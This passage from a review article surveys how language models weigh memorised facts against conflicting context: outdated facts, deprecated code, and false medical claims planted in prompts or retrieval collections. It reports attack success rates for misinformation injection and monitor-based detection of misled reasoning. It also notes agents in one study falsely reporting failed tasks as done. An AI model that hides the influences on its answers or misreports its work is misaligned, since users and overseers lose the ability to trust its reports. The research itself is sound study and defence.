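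Jeripity Venkata also warns that some of the false answers were implausible, because a program picked them at random from answers to the same kind of question. One sentence named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another gave *Breaking Bad*, which first aired in 2008, a director who had died decades earlier. Only Llama clearly resisted letting the sentence alone overwrite well-known facts, and in a minority of the 60 cases where it resisted, the false answer was absurd in this way. Leaving out all 60 cases roughly halved the effect of popularity on Llama in the conversation test. A tester who keeps such implausible items will overestimate how well a model resists believable falsehoods.

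The study did not compare fluent passages with swapped ones, so its claim about the quality of the text depends on the older papers. It also wrongly reports that Longpre's models, in one of those papers, answered from memory about 47% of the time.

### The same evidence with a different question

Fouilhé and colleagues came closer to testing that claim in September 2026, when they repeated an earlier experiment on 31 open-weight models. They replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. All 31 models then followed the context more often, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. GPT-2 medium gained only 1 point because it already followed the bare sentence 94% of the time, while the base version of Qwen3-8B rose from 39% to 97%.

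Qwen3-8B rejected most sentences like "The capital of Poland is London", even though they contain no clue, such as a Warsaw landmark, that the claim is false. So the absence of clues isn't enough to make every model credulous, and the longer passage must make models more credulous in some other way, perhaps just by repeating the claim.

Changing only the question had an even larger effect. In the "Of course" example from the last section, the share of answers that Qwen3-14B gave from memory rose from 0% to 95%. Without "Of course", the unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is" produced 71%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 2.1% to 95.2%. Across five wordings, the gap between the highest and lowest rate was 7–16 points for the GPT-2 models, and above 80 points for at least one model in each of the newer families. In all of these runs, the model was given a single document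 and had not committed to an answer. According to Jeripity Venkata, the quality of the text matters most in this situation, but these differences appeared even though the text stayed the same.

These models received raw text to continue instead of a chat message, and the largest had 32 billion parameters, so the swings may be smaller in a commercial assistant. The format also makes it harder to judge the effect of post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. In these tests, post-training made some models rely more on the context and others more on memory. On average, it lowered Qwen3's reliance on memory by 12.7 points. It raised reliance on memory by 20.9 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 5.0 in the reasoning version. For questions about authors, it lowered reliance on memory by 59.8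 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral.

Model size had a more regular effect. As noted in the last section, larger models tended to rely more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance across all the models and question types (1 would mean that reliance always rises with size). Longpre and colleagues had found the same for T5. But *Prompting GPT-3* found that the larger of two GPT-3 models kept its old answers 7.2% of the time, against 14.8% for the smaller one, and Su and colleagues found that larger models relied less on memory when they had a passage for each side. The trend therefore seems to depend on the task.

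The wording of the false claim matters too. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed the same false claims in 19 ways and tested them on models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using only facts that each model knew. Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), appeals to authority, formal language and a tone suited to small children were more persuasive than average. Hedged claims, questions and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive. Some of this difference is appropriate. A user who writes "My brother believes the capital of France is London" hasn't claimed that it is, so a model that answers "Paris" isn't being stubborn.

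A model can also follow the context without accepting what it says. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the sentence to say that the capital is *not* London, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia still preferred London to the true capital in 68% of cases, compared with 84% for the original sentence. This model was largely repeating a name it had just seen. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 51% to 9%.

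### Are changing facts easier to update?

A second disagreement concerns facts that change over time. DynamicQA found that context is less likely to change a model's answer about them than about stable facts, and MULAN found the opposite. The two differ in method. DynamicQA puts an edited Wikipedia passage before the question and checks whether the answer changes to match it. MULAN starts with facts that the model knows confidently, writes "Imagine that" followed by a false version, and asks the model to complete a sentence. Dey and colleagues ran each method on the other benchmark's facts. These are the shares of answers that changed to match the context for the chat version of Llama 2 7B:

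| | DynamicQA's facts: stable | DynamicQA's facts: changing | MULAN's facts: stable | MULAN's facts: changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicQA's method | 72.5% | 57.7% | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| MULAN's method | 44.3% | 26.6% | 38.7% | 52.4% |

The method affects how often models update overall, but the choice of facts determines whether stable or changing facts look easier to update. Under both methods, changing facts are harder to update than stable ones in DynamicQA's set but easier in MULAN's. The other models mostly show the same pattern, although the base version of Llama 2 showed almost no difference on DynamicQA's facts under MULAN's method (55.1% for stable facts and 55.8% for changing ones).

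Dey and colleagues point to how each benchmark identifies changing facts. MULAN uses the type of fact, so only facts whose correct answers differ over time count as changing. DynamicQA uses Wikipedia edit counts. Of the 2,495 facts it labels as changing, 1,369 had a count of 2, compared with 1 for the stable facts, so many of them may never have changed.

Mislabelled facts can't be the whole explanation, because they would shrink the difference between the two groups but wouldn't reverse it. Something else must make DynamicQA's "changing" facts harder to overwrite. The models were more confident about them, but only by 1 to 4 points.

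MULAN's finding also did not hold consistently across models. When Dey and colleagues applied its method to three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, changing facts were easier to update than stable ones only for the 4-billion-parameter model, by 47.4% to 37.7%. For the 1- and 12-billion-parameter models, stable facts were easier to update by 0.7 and 0.1 points, which is no real difference. They conclude that the question is still open.

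### What a tester has to hold fixed

To show that one model is more stubborn than another, a test must use the same facts for both, and both models must know those facts without being given a source text. The facts should be equally well known, and the false answers should be believable in date as well as category. A comparison between changing and stable facts also needs evidence that the changing facts did change.

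The passages should match in length, in who or what wrote them, and in how often they state the claim. To find out whether clues matter, a tester could take a fluent false passage about London as the American capital and write a second version that differs only in mentioning the Washington Monument instead of an invented landmark. None of the studies above made this comparison.

The instructions, the question and anything that comes before them, including the model's own earlier answer, must also be identical. A single wording may still favor memory or the context, so it is safer to run several natural wordings and report the whole range. A result of "2% from memory" for Qwen3-32B would be accurate for one question format and wrong by 93 percentage points for another.

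## Accepting a correction: old memory against newer text

Most experiments on whether models rely too much on their memory or on the text they are given use false texts. Retrieval is meant for the opposite case, in which the text is right and the model's memory is out of date.

A model's memory can be out of date for two reasons. Sometimes the world has changed since the knowledge cutoff. Meta's Llama 3.2 models, whose training data end in December 2023, cannot have learned that Keir Starmer became British prime minister in July 2024. In other cases, the training data contain both the old fact and the new one, but the old one is more common because people have been writing about it for longer. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases such as "In 2015" in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose data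 run to December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second. After these stages, they prompted two sizes of the model to state the current year, and the answers averaged 2011 and 2016. Both averages reached 2023 only after further training on example instructions and replies.

A model given a new fact can fail in two ways. It may not adopt the fact, and still name Rishi Sunak as prime minister after being told that Keir Starmer has replaced him. Or it may adopt the fact but not use it in further reasoning, naming Starmer as prime minister but Sunak's wife as the prime minister's wife. Asking only for the new fact can't reveal the second failure.

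### One question and one document

The main early evidence on real corrections comes from the 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues mentioned in the last section, which used real documents that contradicted a model's wrong answers. Some of those answers were never true, such as that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873 (it was cholera), so the study covers mistakes as well as outdated facts.

The models rarely kept their old answers; their errors came far more often from misreading the document. Averaged over six question sets, Llama 2 7B gave the correct answer 77.0% of the time, its old answer 1.6% of the time, and a new wrong answer 21.3% of the time.

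The old answers that the model kept often appeared in the document too. When asked who had headlined a Super Bowl halftime show, the model kept its earlier answer, Beyoncé, although the document named Coldplay as the headliner, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. For Llama 2 7B, the document contained the old answer in 33–88% of the cases where the model kept it, depending on the collection, compared with 5–28% of all conflicts. The chance of keeping the old answer was 4 to 11 percentage points higher when the document contained it.

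To test whether the old answer's presence was the cause, Kortukov and colleagues inserted it after the document, labelled "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Llama 2 then gave its old answer 12.0% of the time, up from 0.4%, and its correct answers fell from 90.3% to 77.3%. The larger Mixtral model's rate of old answers rose only from 0.1% to 2.8%. Some of the increase may come from copying whatever name appears just before the question. Inserting a different wrong answer in the same place would show how much of the effect depends on the model's memory.

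The effect matters in practice because real corrections often include the information they replace. The Devers press release mentions both Boston and San Francisco, and an article about a new prime minister will usually name the previous one.

### When the answer is several steps away

Take the question "Where was the spouse of the current UK prime minister born?", asked in September 2025. The answer depends on three facts:

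1. The prime minister is Keir Starmer.
2. Starmer's wife is Victoria Starmer.
3. Victoria Starmer was born in London.

Asked where the British prime minister's wife was born, a model whose memory ends in 2023 goes from Sunak to his wife, Akshata Murty, to her birthplace, Hubli in India. Suppose the model already knows who Starmer's wife is and where she was born, so a tester tells it only that Starmer is now prime minister. The model then has to update the prime minister, the wife and the birthplace. It will still answer Hubli if it ignores the new fact, or if it names Starmer but then continues with Murty. In the second case, only the written reasoning shows that it took in the correction.

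Van Adrichem and colleagues found a wide gap between a model's direct answers and what its other behaviour implies. They gave small open models fragments such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb with that of a present or future one. They took the first year for which the past tense was no longer more probable as the current year implied by the model's verbs. They then named a different current year in the prompt. Across 351 such years, the models gave the new year as the current one 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verbs matched it only 1.7% of the time. For example, a model told that it is 2040 will usually give 2040 as the current year, but still continue "In 2035 there" with "will be". This test measures only the next word in a fragment, and doesn't show that the model would get a user's question about dates wrong.

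### TRACK: 1,500 problems with the missing facts supplied

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, published in January 2026, tested such chains on a larger scale. Its benchmark, TRACK, has 500 problems in each of three domains:

- *General knowledge*: questions like the one about the prime minister's spouse, with two to six links taken from the database Wikidata in September 2025.
- *Code*: programming tasks that require particular library functions, with the library's version stated. A model might use `append` from the data library pandas, for example, when the current version requires `concat`.
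- *Mathematics*: problems whose "facts" are steps of the solution, such as the length of a triangle's third side. These don't go out of date, so supplying one is closer to giving a hint than a correction.

Solving a problem takes four or five facts on average. The researchers sampled the model's closed-book answers to find which facts it lacked, then added only those facts to the prompt, with an instruction to update its knowledge with them and an example of how to do so.

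They scored the final answer and the reasoning separately. To pass on reasoning, the response had to imply every required fact, including those the model already knew. The combined score required both a correct answer and complete reasoning, so lucky answers didn't count. If Murty had also been born in London, a model that ignored the correction would have given the right birthplace but still failed the combined score.

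The table gives the combined score in percent, first without the missing facts and then with them. The figures in brackets are the scores with both the missing facts and longer thinking before the answer. In the last row, the bracketed figures are for o4-mini, a reasoning model that the researchers treated as having the same knowledge as GPT-4.1-mini.

| Model | General knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
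|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.9 → 1.1 | 5.7 → 4.1 | 20.0 → 22.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 → 7.3 | 15.3 → 16.8 | 40.5 → 40.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5 → 13.1 | 18.7 → 18.1 | 34.8 → 33.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5 → 83.6 (6.4) | 17.4 → 18.3 (15.5) | 48.3 → 49.2 (7.1) |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.7 → 80.5 (46.9) | 24.7 → 28.2 (22.8) | 63.0 → 62.3 (36.5) |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3 → 77.7 (73.6) | 27.2 → 27.8 (26.5) | 68.8 → 70.7 (70.7) |
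| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 → 70.8 (79.6) | 35.9 → 36.8 (40.6) | 79.3 → 86.4 (87.2) |

On general knowledge, the facts helped the Qwen3 and GPT models greatly but hardly helped the Llama models. Oddly, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat an 11-billion-parameter Llama model by 70 points, even though Llama models readily follow the text in other tests. The prompt's format may have suited one family better than the other.

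#### Did true facts make models worse?

The paper's table only weakly supports its most striking claim, that supplying true facts can lower performance. When the researchers simply added the facts, every drop was within the margin of error, which is up to about 4 points on each score. Scores fell clearly only when the models also thought for longer or used MeLLo, a method that splits the problem into smaller questions and looks up a supplied fact for each. MeLLo lowered the 11-billion-parameter Llama's mathematics score from 34.8% to 20.3%.

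With longer thinking, Qwen3 4B's combined score in mathematics fell from 63.0% to 36.5%. The same facts without the longer thinking left the score at 62.3%, so the facts did not cause the drop. The combined score fell because fewer responses contained all the required steps, even though correct final answers rose from 74.1% to 87.5%. The model may have worked out the steps in its thinking and left them out of the written answer.

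That doesn't explain every drop in accuracy. On general knowledge, the smallest Qwen3 model got 90.9% of final answers right when given the facts, but only 51.2% when it also thought for longer.

#### Why code barely improved

GPT-4.1-mini lacked a required fact in only 119 of the 500 programming problems. Supplying the missing facts raised its score on those problems from 34.5% to 39.5%, with a margin of error of about 8 points on each figure. On the 363 general-knowledge problems where it lacked a required fact, doing the same raised its score from 7.3% to 74.8%.

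The paper also uses code as its main example of a model adopting the facts and then reasoning badly. With the facts supplied, 77.0% of o4-mini's programs used all the required functions properly, but only 40.6% of its programs did so and also worked. Nearly half of the programs that used the functions properly therefore failed. Without any supplied facts, GPT-4.1-mini's figures were 71.9% and 35.9%, so half of its programs that used the functions properly failed too. The failures therefore probably reflect the difficulty of the programming more than any trouble with the correction. The code scores are also less certain than the others, because the researchers had trouble building the test environments and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each program would pass.

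#### More facts, and where the chain breaks

In a further experiment, the prompt contained the missing facts for 10, 100 or 500 problems at once, as it might if a company gave a model its whole list of updates. With the facts for all 500 general-knowledge problems, Qwen3 1.7B's score fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, and Qwen3 8B's from 77.7% to 51.5%, or from 73.6% to 11.2% with longer thinking. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%, and o4-mini fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. In mathematics, o4-mini fell further, from 87.2% to 80.7%, while code scores hardly changed for any model. Most of the added facts were irrelevant to the problem being solved, so these drops reflect difficulty finding the right fact more than difficulty accepting it.

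The researchers also recorded where each reasoning chain broke. They called the first required fact missing from it a direct failure, and any later missing facts error propagation. If a model sticks with Sunak, that is one direct failure, and the missing facts about the wife and the birthplace are two propagated ones. When the facts were simply added, direct failures made up 7.9–14.6% of all required facts, depending on the domain, and propagated ones 7.6–32.2%. Some direct failures involved facts that the model had known closed-book. However, the researchers counted every later omission as propagated, whether or not the first mistake caused it.

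### Functions that no longer exist

A model's memory of programming easily goes out of date, since libraries rename and remove functions while old code stays online. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) created this kind of conflict artificially within a single domain, Python. They first had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve short programming problems. They then picked a function or an operator (a symbol such as +) from each model's own solution, told the model that Python had removed it, and posed the problem again. In a third version, they said that a function with a new name did exactly the same job. The table shows how often the models complied.

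| | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the "removed" function | 5.1% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| Avoided the "removed" operator | 5.3% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| Used only the replacement function | 1.9% | 9.4% | 25.7% |
| Used both old and replacement functions | 3.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

Even the largest model kept using the forbidden function more than 80% of the time when it wasn't given a replacement. When it was given one, it complied more often but made more mistakes. About 81% of its programs that avoided the forbidden function worked, compared with 55% of those that used only the replacement. The share of all its programs that both complied and worked was 14.1% with or without a replacement. For the 3-billion-parameter model, naming a replacement cut that share from 11.1% to 4.1%.

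The same 8-billion-parameter model accepted a false Olympic champion 76.7% of the time and a false national capital 0.5% of the time. Basic Python is evidently closer to the capitals, because the model has seen it so often. The claims about Python were also false, unlike real library updates, and a programmer would doubt them too. The low acceptance rates therefore may not carry over to genuine changes in less familiar libraries.

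The problem is milder in studies of real libraries. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), a baseline model solved 30.5% of tasks counting solutions that used outdated functions and 22.0% without them, so more than a quarter of its successes relied on outdated functions. Retrieving the documentation narrowed the gap from 8.5 to 3.7 percentage points.

The form of the correction also matters. *LibEvoBench* (2026) found that putting the right documentation in the prompt improved frontier and open-weight models' use of functions by 10–20 points, while stating the library's version made no measurable difference. The documentation contains the new fact, whereas a version number only identifies which of the model's mixed memories to use.

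*When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure more cleanly than TRACK does for code. A program counts as adopting a change if it at least attempts to use the new function, even with the wrong parameters. The researchers then run the program in the exact library version that introduced the change to test whether the model can also use the function correctly.

### What has improved, and what newer models still get wrong

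Strong models now almost always adopt a new fact when the prompt states it plainly. As the last section showed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 nearly always adopt even a false one. Models have also become better at carrying a new fact through several steps of reasoning. When given the missing facts, o4-mini (April 2025) answered 93.8% of TRACK's general-knowledge problems correctly.

The well-known cases of models rejecting the news have a different cause. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it rejected his statement that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it initially had no internet access. Its replies accused Karpathy of trickery,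 but once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologised.

A model can also work with a recent text without accepting it as true. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes how its author, who writes a newsletter about current events in AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit a piece. The summary of the model's reasoning described the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", and the model carried on editing. The edit alone would not have shown that the model was treating the text as fiction.

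A more serious case followed in January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The magazine Wired asked the free versions of several chatbots why the United States had done so. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to the report quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity, an AI search service, also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's Gemini did not. Some doubt was reasonable, because the question assumed the capture without giving evidence of it, but a flat denial was unjustified because the model had no newer text to tell it about that day. Columbia Journalism Review observes that these products can in theory handle breaking news but may not be optimized for it.

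AI agents can fail even when they have the newer text. In *Experience Rot* (November 2026), Xu, Yin and colleagues gave six models tasks in simple calendar, to-do and email programs. In one task, an agent schedules a meeting and enters the participants in a field called "attendees". The field's name then changes to "guests" without an announcement, and the user asks for another meeting. The agent receives an up-to-date description of the program that lists "guests", but often still writes "attendees". The program accepts the request and saves a meeting with no participants.

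The outdated knowledge is the agent's own earlier action, which is still in the conversation, so the conflict is between two parts of the context. Agents often follow the older part. With complete documentation available, agents new to the task succeeded 88–100% of the time, depending on the kind of change. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 26–49% of the time, and the 49% was for cases where the description in front of them showed the new name. These agents looked up the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. The models included DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash but none of the strongest public ones, which may check more often. A user would have had little chance of noticing the mistake, because the agent reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation.

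## Rejecting a falsehood: misinformation placed in the context

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving up a correct answer because its context contains a false claim. The claim may be a mistake. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis that staff copy from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history. An attacker can also plant false documents in a collection that a retrieval system searches. Most of the evidence below comes from medicine, where exam questions with agreed answers are plentiful.

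### One false sentence in a medical question

MedMisBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in June 2026, has 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five existing collections. About a fifth of the questions are in Chinese. Each wrong option has its own false supporting sentence, 48,889 in total. In the main test, the model sees a question with only one of these sentences.

The sentences contain five kinds of falsehood. The figure after each is the average attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that turned wrong:

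- *Invented exceptions* (64.1%): for example, that a mother's recent vaccination exempts her family from preventive antibiotics.
- *Altered thresholds* (60.9%): a wrong number in a rule, such as the blood pressure above which a heart-attack patient should get a certain drug.
- *Reversed relationships* (53.4%): a wrong direction or order, such as giving an antibiotic before the scan that should come first.
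- *Reinterpreted clues* (50.4%): a real symptom from the case, presented as proof of the wrong disease.
- *Irrelevant details* (20.9%): a striking fact that has no bearing on the answer.

Each sentence is also framed as a plain statement of fact, as something the patient or a relative believes, or as the content of an official source such as a guideline, discharge note or hospital protocol.

With one false sentence in the prompt, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the attack success rate was 51.5%. In most of these cases, the model switched to the option that the false sentence supported. The table gives the results for all eleven configurations, with the reasoning effort in brackets. The last three columns split the attack success rate by framing.

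| Model | Accuracy without the claim | Accuracy with it | Attack success | Plain statement | Patient's belief | Official source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 83.5% | 29.9% | 65.0% | 84.6% | 13.9% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low) | 83.1% | 32.6% | 61.7% | 77.3% | 13.6% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 81.3% | 53.0% | 36.1% | 55.1% | 6.0% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (none) | 74.9% | 47.8% | 39.6% | 53.4% | 10.3% | 54.1% |
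| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (medium) | 75.6% | 47.5% | 39.9% | 58.2% | 12.1% | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (low) | 70.3% | 43.2% | 42.6% | 56.5% | 15.3% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (medium) | 77.6% | 37.2% | 54.0% | 67.7% | 14.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (minimal) | 71.0% | 47.4% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 30.6% | 59.4% | 73.1% | 23.2% | 80.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 22.2% | 65.1% | 75.4% | 38.0% | 80.9% |
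| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 74.1% | 43.3% | 77.3% |
| Average | 71.1% | 38.0% | 51.5% | 65.2% | 18.5% | 69.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy without false claims, 83.5%, but gave up 65.0% of its correct answers when false claims were added to the context. GPT-5.4 scored two points lower and gave up 36.1%. A hospital that chose between them on exam scores would therefore pick the model that is nearly twice as easy to mislead.

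These rates are high, but lower than in Jeripity Venkata's test, where one false sentence about a film or book led Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to abandon at least 97% of known answers. One likely reason is that medical questions often describe a case whose details still point to the right answer. Another is that about a third of the false claims are only patients' beliefs, which models mostly disregard.

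More reasoning did not reliably help. It lowered attack success by about 3 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude, but raised it by 3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 16.5 points for Flash-Lite. With more reasoning, Flash-Lite answered more questions correctly when there was no false claim, but its accuracy fell from 47.4% to 37.2% when there was one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that more reasoning makes some model families less able to reject a false rule, but they did not analyse the reasoning in enough detail to show how.

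A false claim is most dangerous when it is the only text on the point. The average attack success rate fell to 18.7% when a true sentence for the right option appeared with false ones for the others. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning lost only 4.2% of its correct answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning lost 8.0%, but MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, lost 52.0%. The test doesn't show whether the true sentence helped the model recall the answer or whether the false sentences cancelled each other out by supporting different options.

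### Were the claims really false, and did they matter?

The benchmark's 14-member clinical panel reviewed 89 of the English questions. In 27% of them, the panel did not consider the planted sentence clearly false, usually because it was borderline or its truth depended on the setting. In a smaller share, roughly 16%, the panel doubted that the original answer still held.

This probably inflates the headline figure but can't account for all of it. If the sample is representative, then even if the models switched answers on every question that lacked a clear falsehood, they would still have given up about a third of their correct answers on the rest, since (51.5 − 27)/73 is 34%.

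A Gemini model wrote the false sentences, and another Gemini model was among the easiest to mislead, so the choice of writer may also have biased the results. Zhou and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 write new sentences for 600 questions. With these, attack success hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 63.8% to 63.0%) and rose from 35.0% to 40.6% for Claude.

The panel also rated the harm that could follow if someone acted on a model's response. They reviewed 89 responses from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

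- 34 responses (38.2%) were wrong, relied on the false claim and could have caused serious harm.
- 41 (46.1%) were wrong, with low or moderate potential for harm.
- 5 (5.6%) gave the right answer and rejected the claim.
- 9 (10.1%) were mixed.

The 38.2% comes from a sample that must consist mostly of responses the false claim had already changed, so it is not the share of all responses that would be dangerous. At least 84% of the reviewed responses were wrong, far more than these models' attack success rates would produce. Harm is also difficult to judge, and two reviewers rating the same response gave it the same harm score 62.5% of the time. The study used the more severe of the two ratings. Requiring both reviewers to put a response in the worst category would have lowered the share to 20.2%.

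### Whose claim is it?

False claims attributed to an official source misled the models most often, at an average rate of 69.5%, compared with 65.2% for plain statements and 18.5% for claims attributed to a patient. Plain statements misled both Claude configurations and GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning more often than official-sounding ones did. The higher average for official sources comes mostly from the Gemini and open-weight models.

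This result isn't explained by which questions happened to be paired with which framings. Zhou and colleagues rotated the framings on 600 questions and retested three models, and the patients' claims remained by far the weakest. In the harm review, official-sounding claims were even less likely than plain statements to produce a response in the worst category, although that finding is based on few cases.

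There is good reason for models to treat a patient's claim differently from a plain statement of the diagnosis. If the patient doesn't have herpes, the statement "the patient has herpes" contradicts the correct diagnosis, but "the patient believes this is herpes" can still be true.

The framing may also explain some of the differences between the five kinds of falsehood. Linzmayer and Elhadad reused most of the questions and found no comparable effect of the kind of falsehood. They warn that the differences between kinds are confounded with differences in framing.

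A second large study, which Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026, also found that authority has a small effect. They tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the three collections of texts they used. The first consisted of real hospital discharge notes, and doctors had inserted one false recommendation into each. The second had 140 health myths from online forums, and the third had simulated cases that doctors had checked. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the number of simulated cases as 300.

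The researchers asked each model whether the text contained medical errors, first neutrally and then with each of ten misleading arguments. Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews health claims, reports that models accepted the false claim 32% of the time with the neutral prompt, 35% when the prompt said a senior doctor endorsed it, and 34% when the prompt warned of dire consequences for ignoring it. It also reports that most of the other arguments reduced acceptance. An appeal to popularity, such as "everyone says this works", reduced it to about one in eight.

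Even the 3-point effect of the senior doctor may not be due to authority alone, because the question also changed. One neutral prompt asked whether the recommendation contained any incorrect information, so a model accepted the false claim by answering "no". The version with the senior doctor asked whether the model considered the statement correct, so accepting it meant answering "yes". A model with a slight tendency to answer "yes" would therefore look more deferential to doctors.

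The type of text seemed to matter far more. Models accepted 46% of the false recommendations in discharge notes but only 9% of the forum myths. Science-Based Medicine attributes this to the formal style of the notes and writes that models accepted the same false claims less often in casual language. But the claims differed too. The notes contained newly invented advice, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, while the forum posts repeated common rumours, and the training data probably contain rebuttals of those as well. A test of style alone would have to put the same claim in both kinds of text.

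GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the small Gemma-3-4B accepted up to 64%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. According to a *Lancet* commentary reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones, which fits MedGemma's poor results on MedMisBench. The study did not first establish what each model knew, so some of these failures may be due to ignorance.

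### Does the answer show what swayed it?

A reader could catch a misled answer more easily if it mentioned the false claim. In September 2026, Linzmayer and Elhadad tested how often misled answers do this, using 8,627 MedMisBench questions and three models: GPT-5.4, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They compared two kinds of planted sentence, MedMisBench's fabricated medical claim and a bare assertion that a particular wrong option was correct.

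For a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-4.1 judged whether the visible answer mentioned the planted sentence. A person labelled 100 of the same items and almost always agreed with its judgments. The first two rows of the table cover all 8,627 questions, and the others cover the subset.

| | DeepSeek-R1 14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the planted option: fabricated claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
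| Chose the planted option: bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Answer did not mention the fabricated claim | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Answer did not mention the bare assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Chose the planted option, among answers that did not mention the fabricated claim | 9% | 15% | 2% |
| Chose the planted option, among answers that did not mention the bare assertion | 88% | 72% | 61% |

The bare assertion misled all three models more often than the fabricated claim, although it gave no reason to believe it. Its influence was also much harder to see in the answers. Multiplying the figures for GPT-5.4 shows that about 53% of its answers followed the bare assertion without mentioning it, compared with about 1% for the fabricated claim.

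Claims attributed to a patient again had little effect. A bare assertion raised GPT-5.4's probability of choosing the planted option by 71 percentage points when attributed to an official source, 53 points when unattributed, and 4 points when attributed to a patient. Authority seems to matter more when the sentence gives no other reason to believe the claim.

The paper calls these mentions "disclosure" but applies a different standard to each kind of sentence. An answer discloses the bare assertion only if it refers to the assertion itself, but it discloses the fabricated claim if it repeats or paraphrases the claim, as a model would naturally do when explaining its choice. A response that presents the false claim as established medical fact therefore counts as disclosing it, even though the reader cannot tell that it came from the supplied text. This makes the gap between the two kinds of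 sentence look larger than it would under a single standard.

Models that reason before answering mention the planted text more often in that reasoning. The two open-weight models didn't mention it in only 2–19% of their reasoning traces (the written steps before the answer). OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5.4's full traces, so this figure isn't available for it.

A trace can lead the model to the planted answer even if it never mentions the planted sentence. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from DeepSeek-R1, cut them off at various points, and had the model continue them with the planted sentence removed from the question. The planted option typically reached a 50% chance of being chosen about a third of the way through the trace for fabricated claims, and almost three quarters of the way through for bare assertions. They had no comparable traces from unaltered questions, so the later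 rise may just reflect when the model normally settles on an answer.

They also tested whether another model could spot misled answers. GPT-4.1-mini read either the trace or the visible answer, without seeing the planted sentence or the correct option, and rated how likely it was that something other than the medical evidence had influenced the decision. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of normal responses, it detected 46% of misled decisions from gpt-oss-120b's traces, and 78% when given a description of typical warning signs. From visible answers, it detected at most 32%. The researchers drew the description from the same data they tested on, so the 78% may not hold for new cases.

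### Medicine and law

A false legal text can be harder to reject than a false medical claim. A model may know enough medicine to notice when a guideline is wrong about how the body works. But in law, official texts make the rules, so a regulation the model remembers no longer applies if a later one repeals it.

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) compared law and medicine. For law, they created 1,127 multiple-choice questions from pairs of European Union legal acts in which one act affects the other, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Each model answered from memory, then with the two genuine documents, and then with altered versions. The alterations changed details such as dates, jurisdictions or the order of precedence, and pointed to a wrong option without stating it. For medicine, the researchers used exam questions from MedQA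 and altered the accompanying background passages in a similar way.

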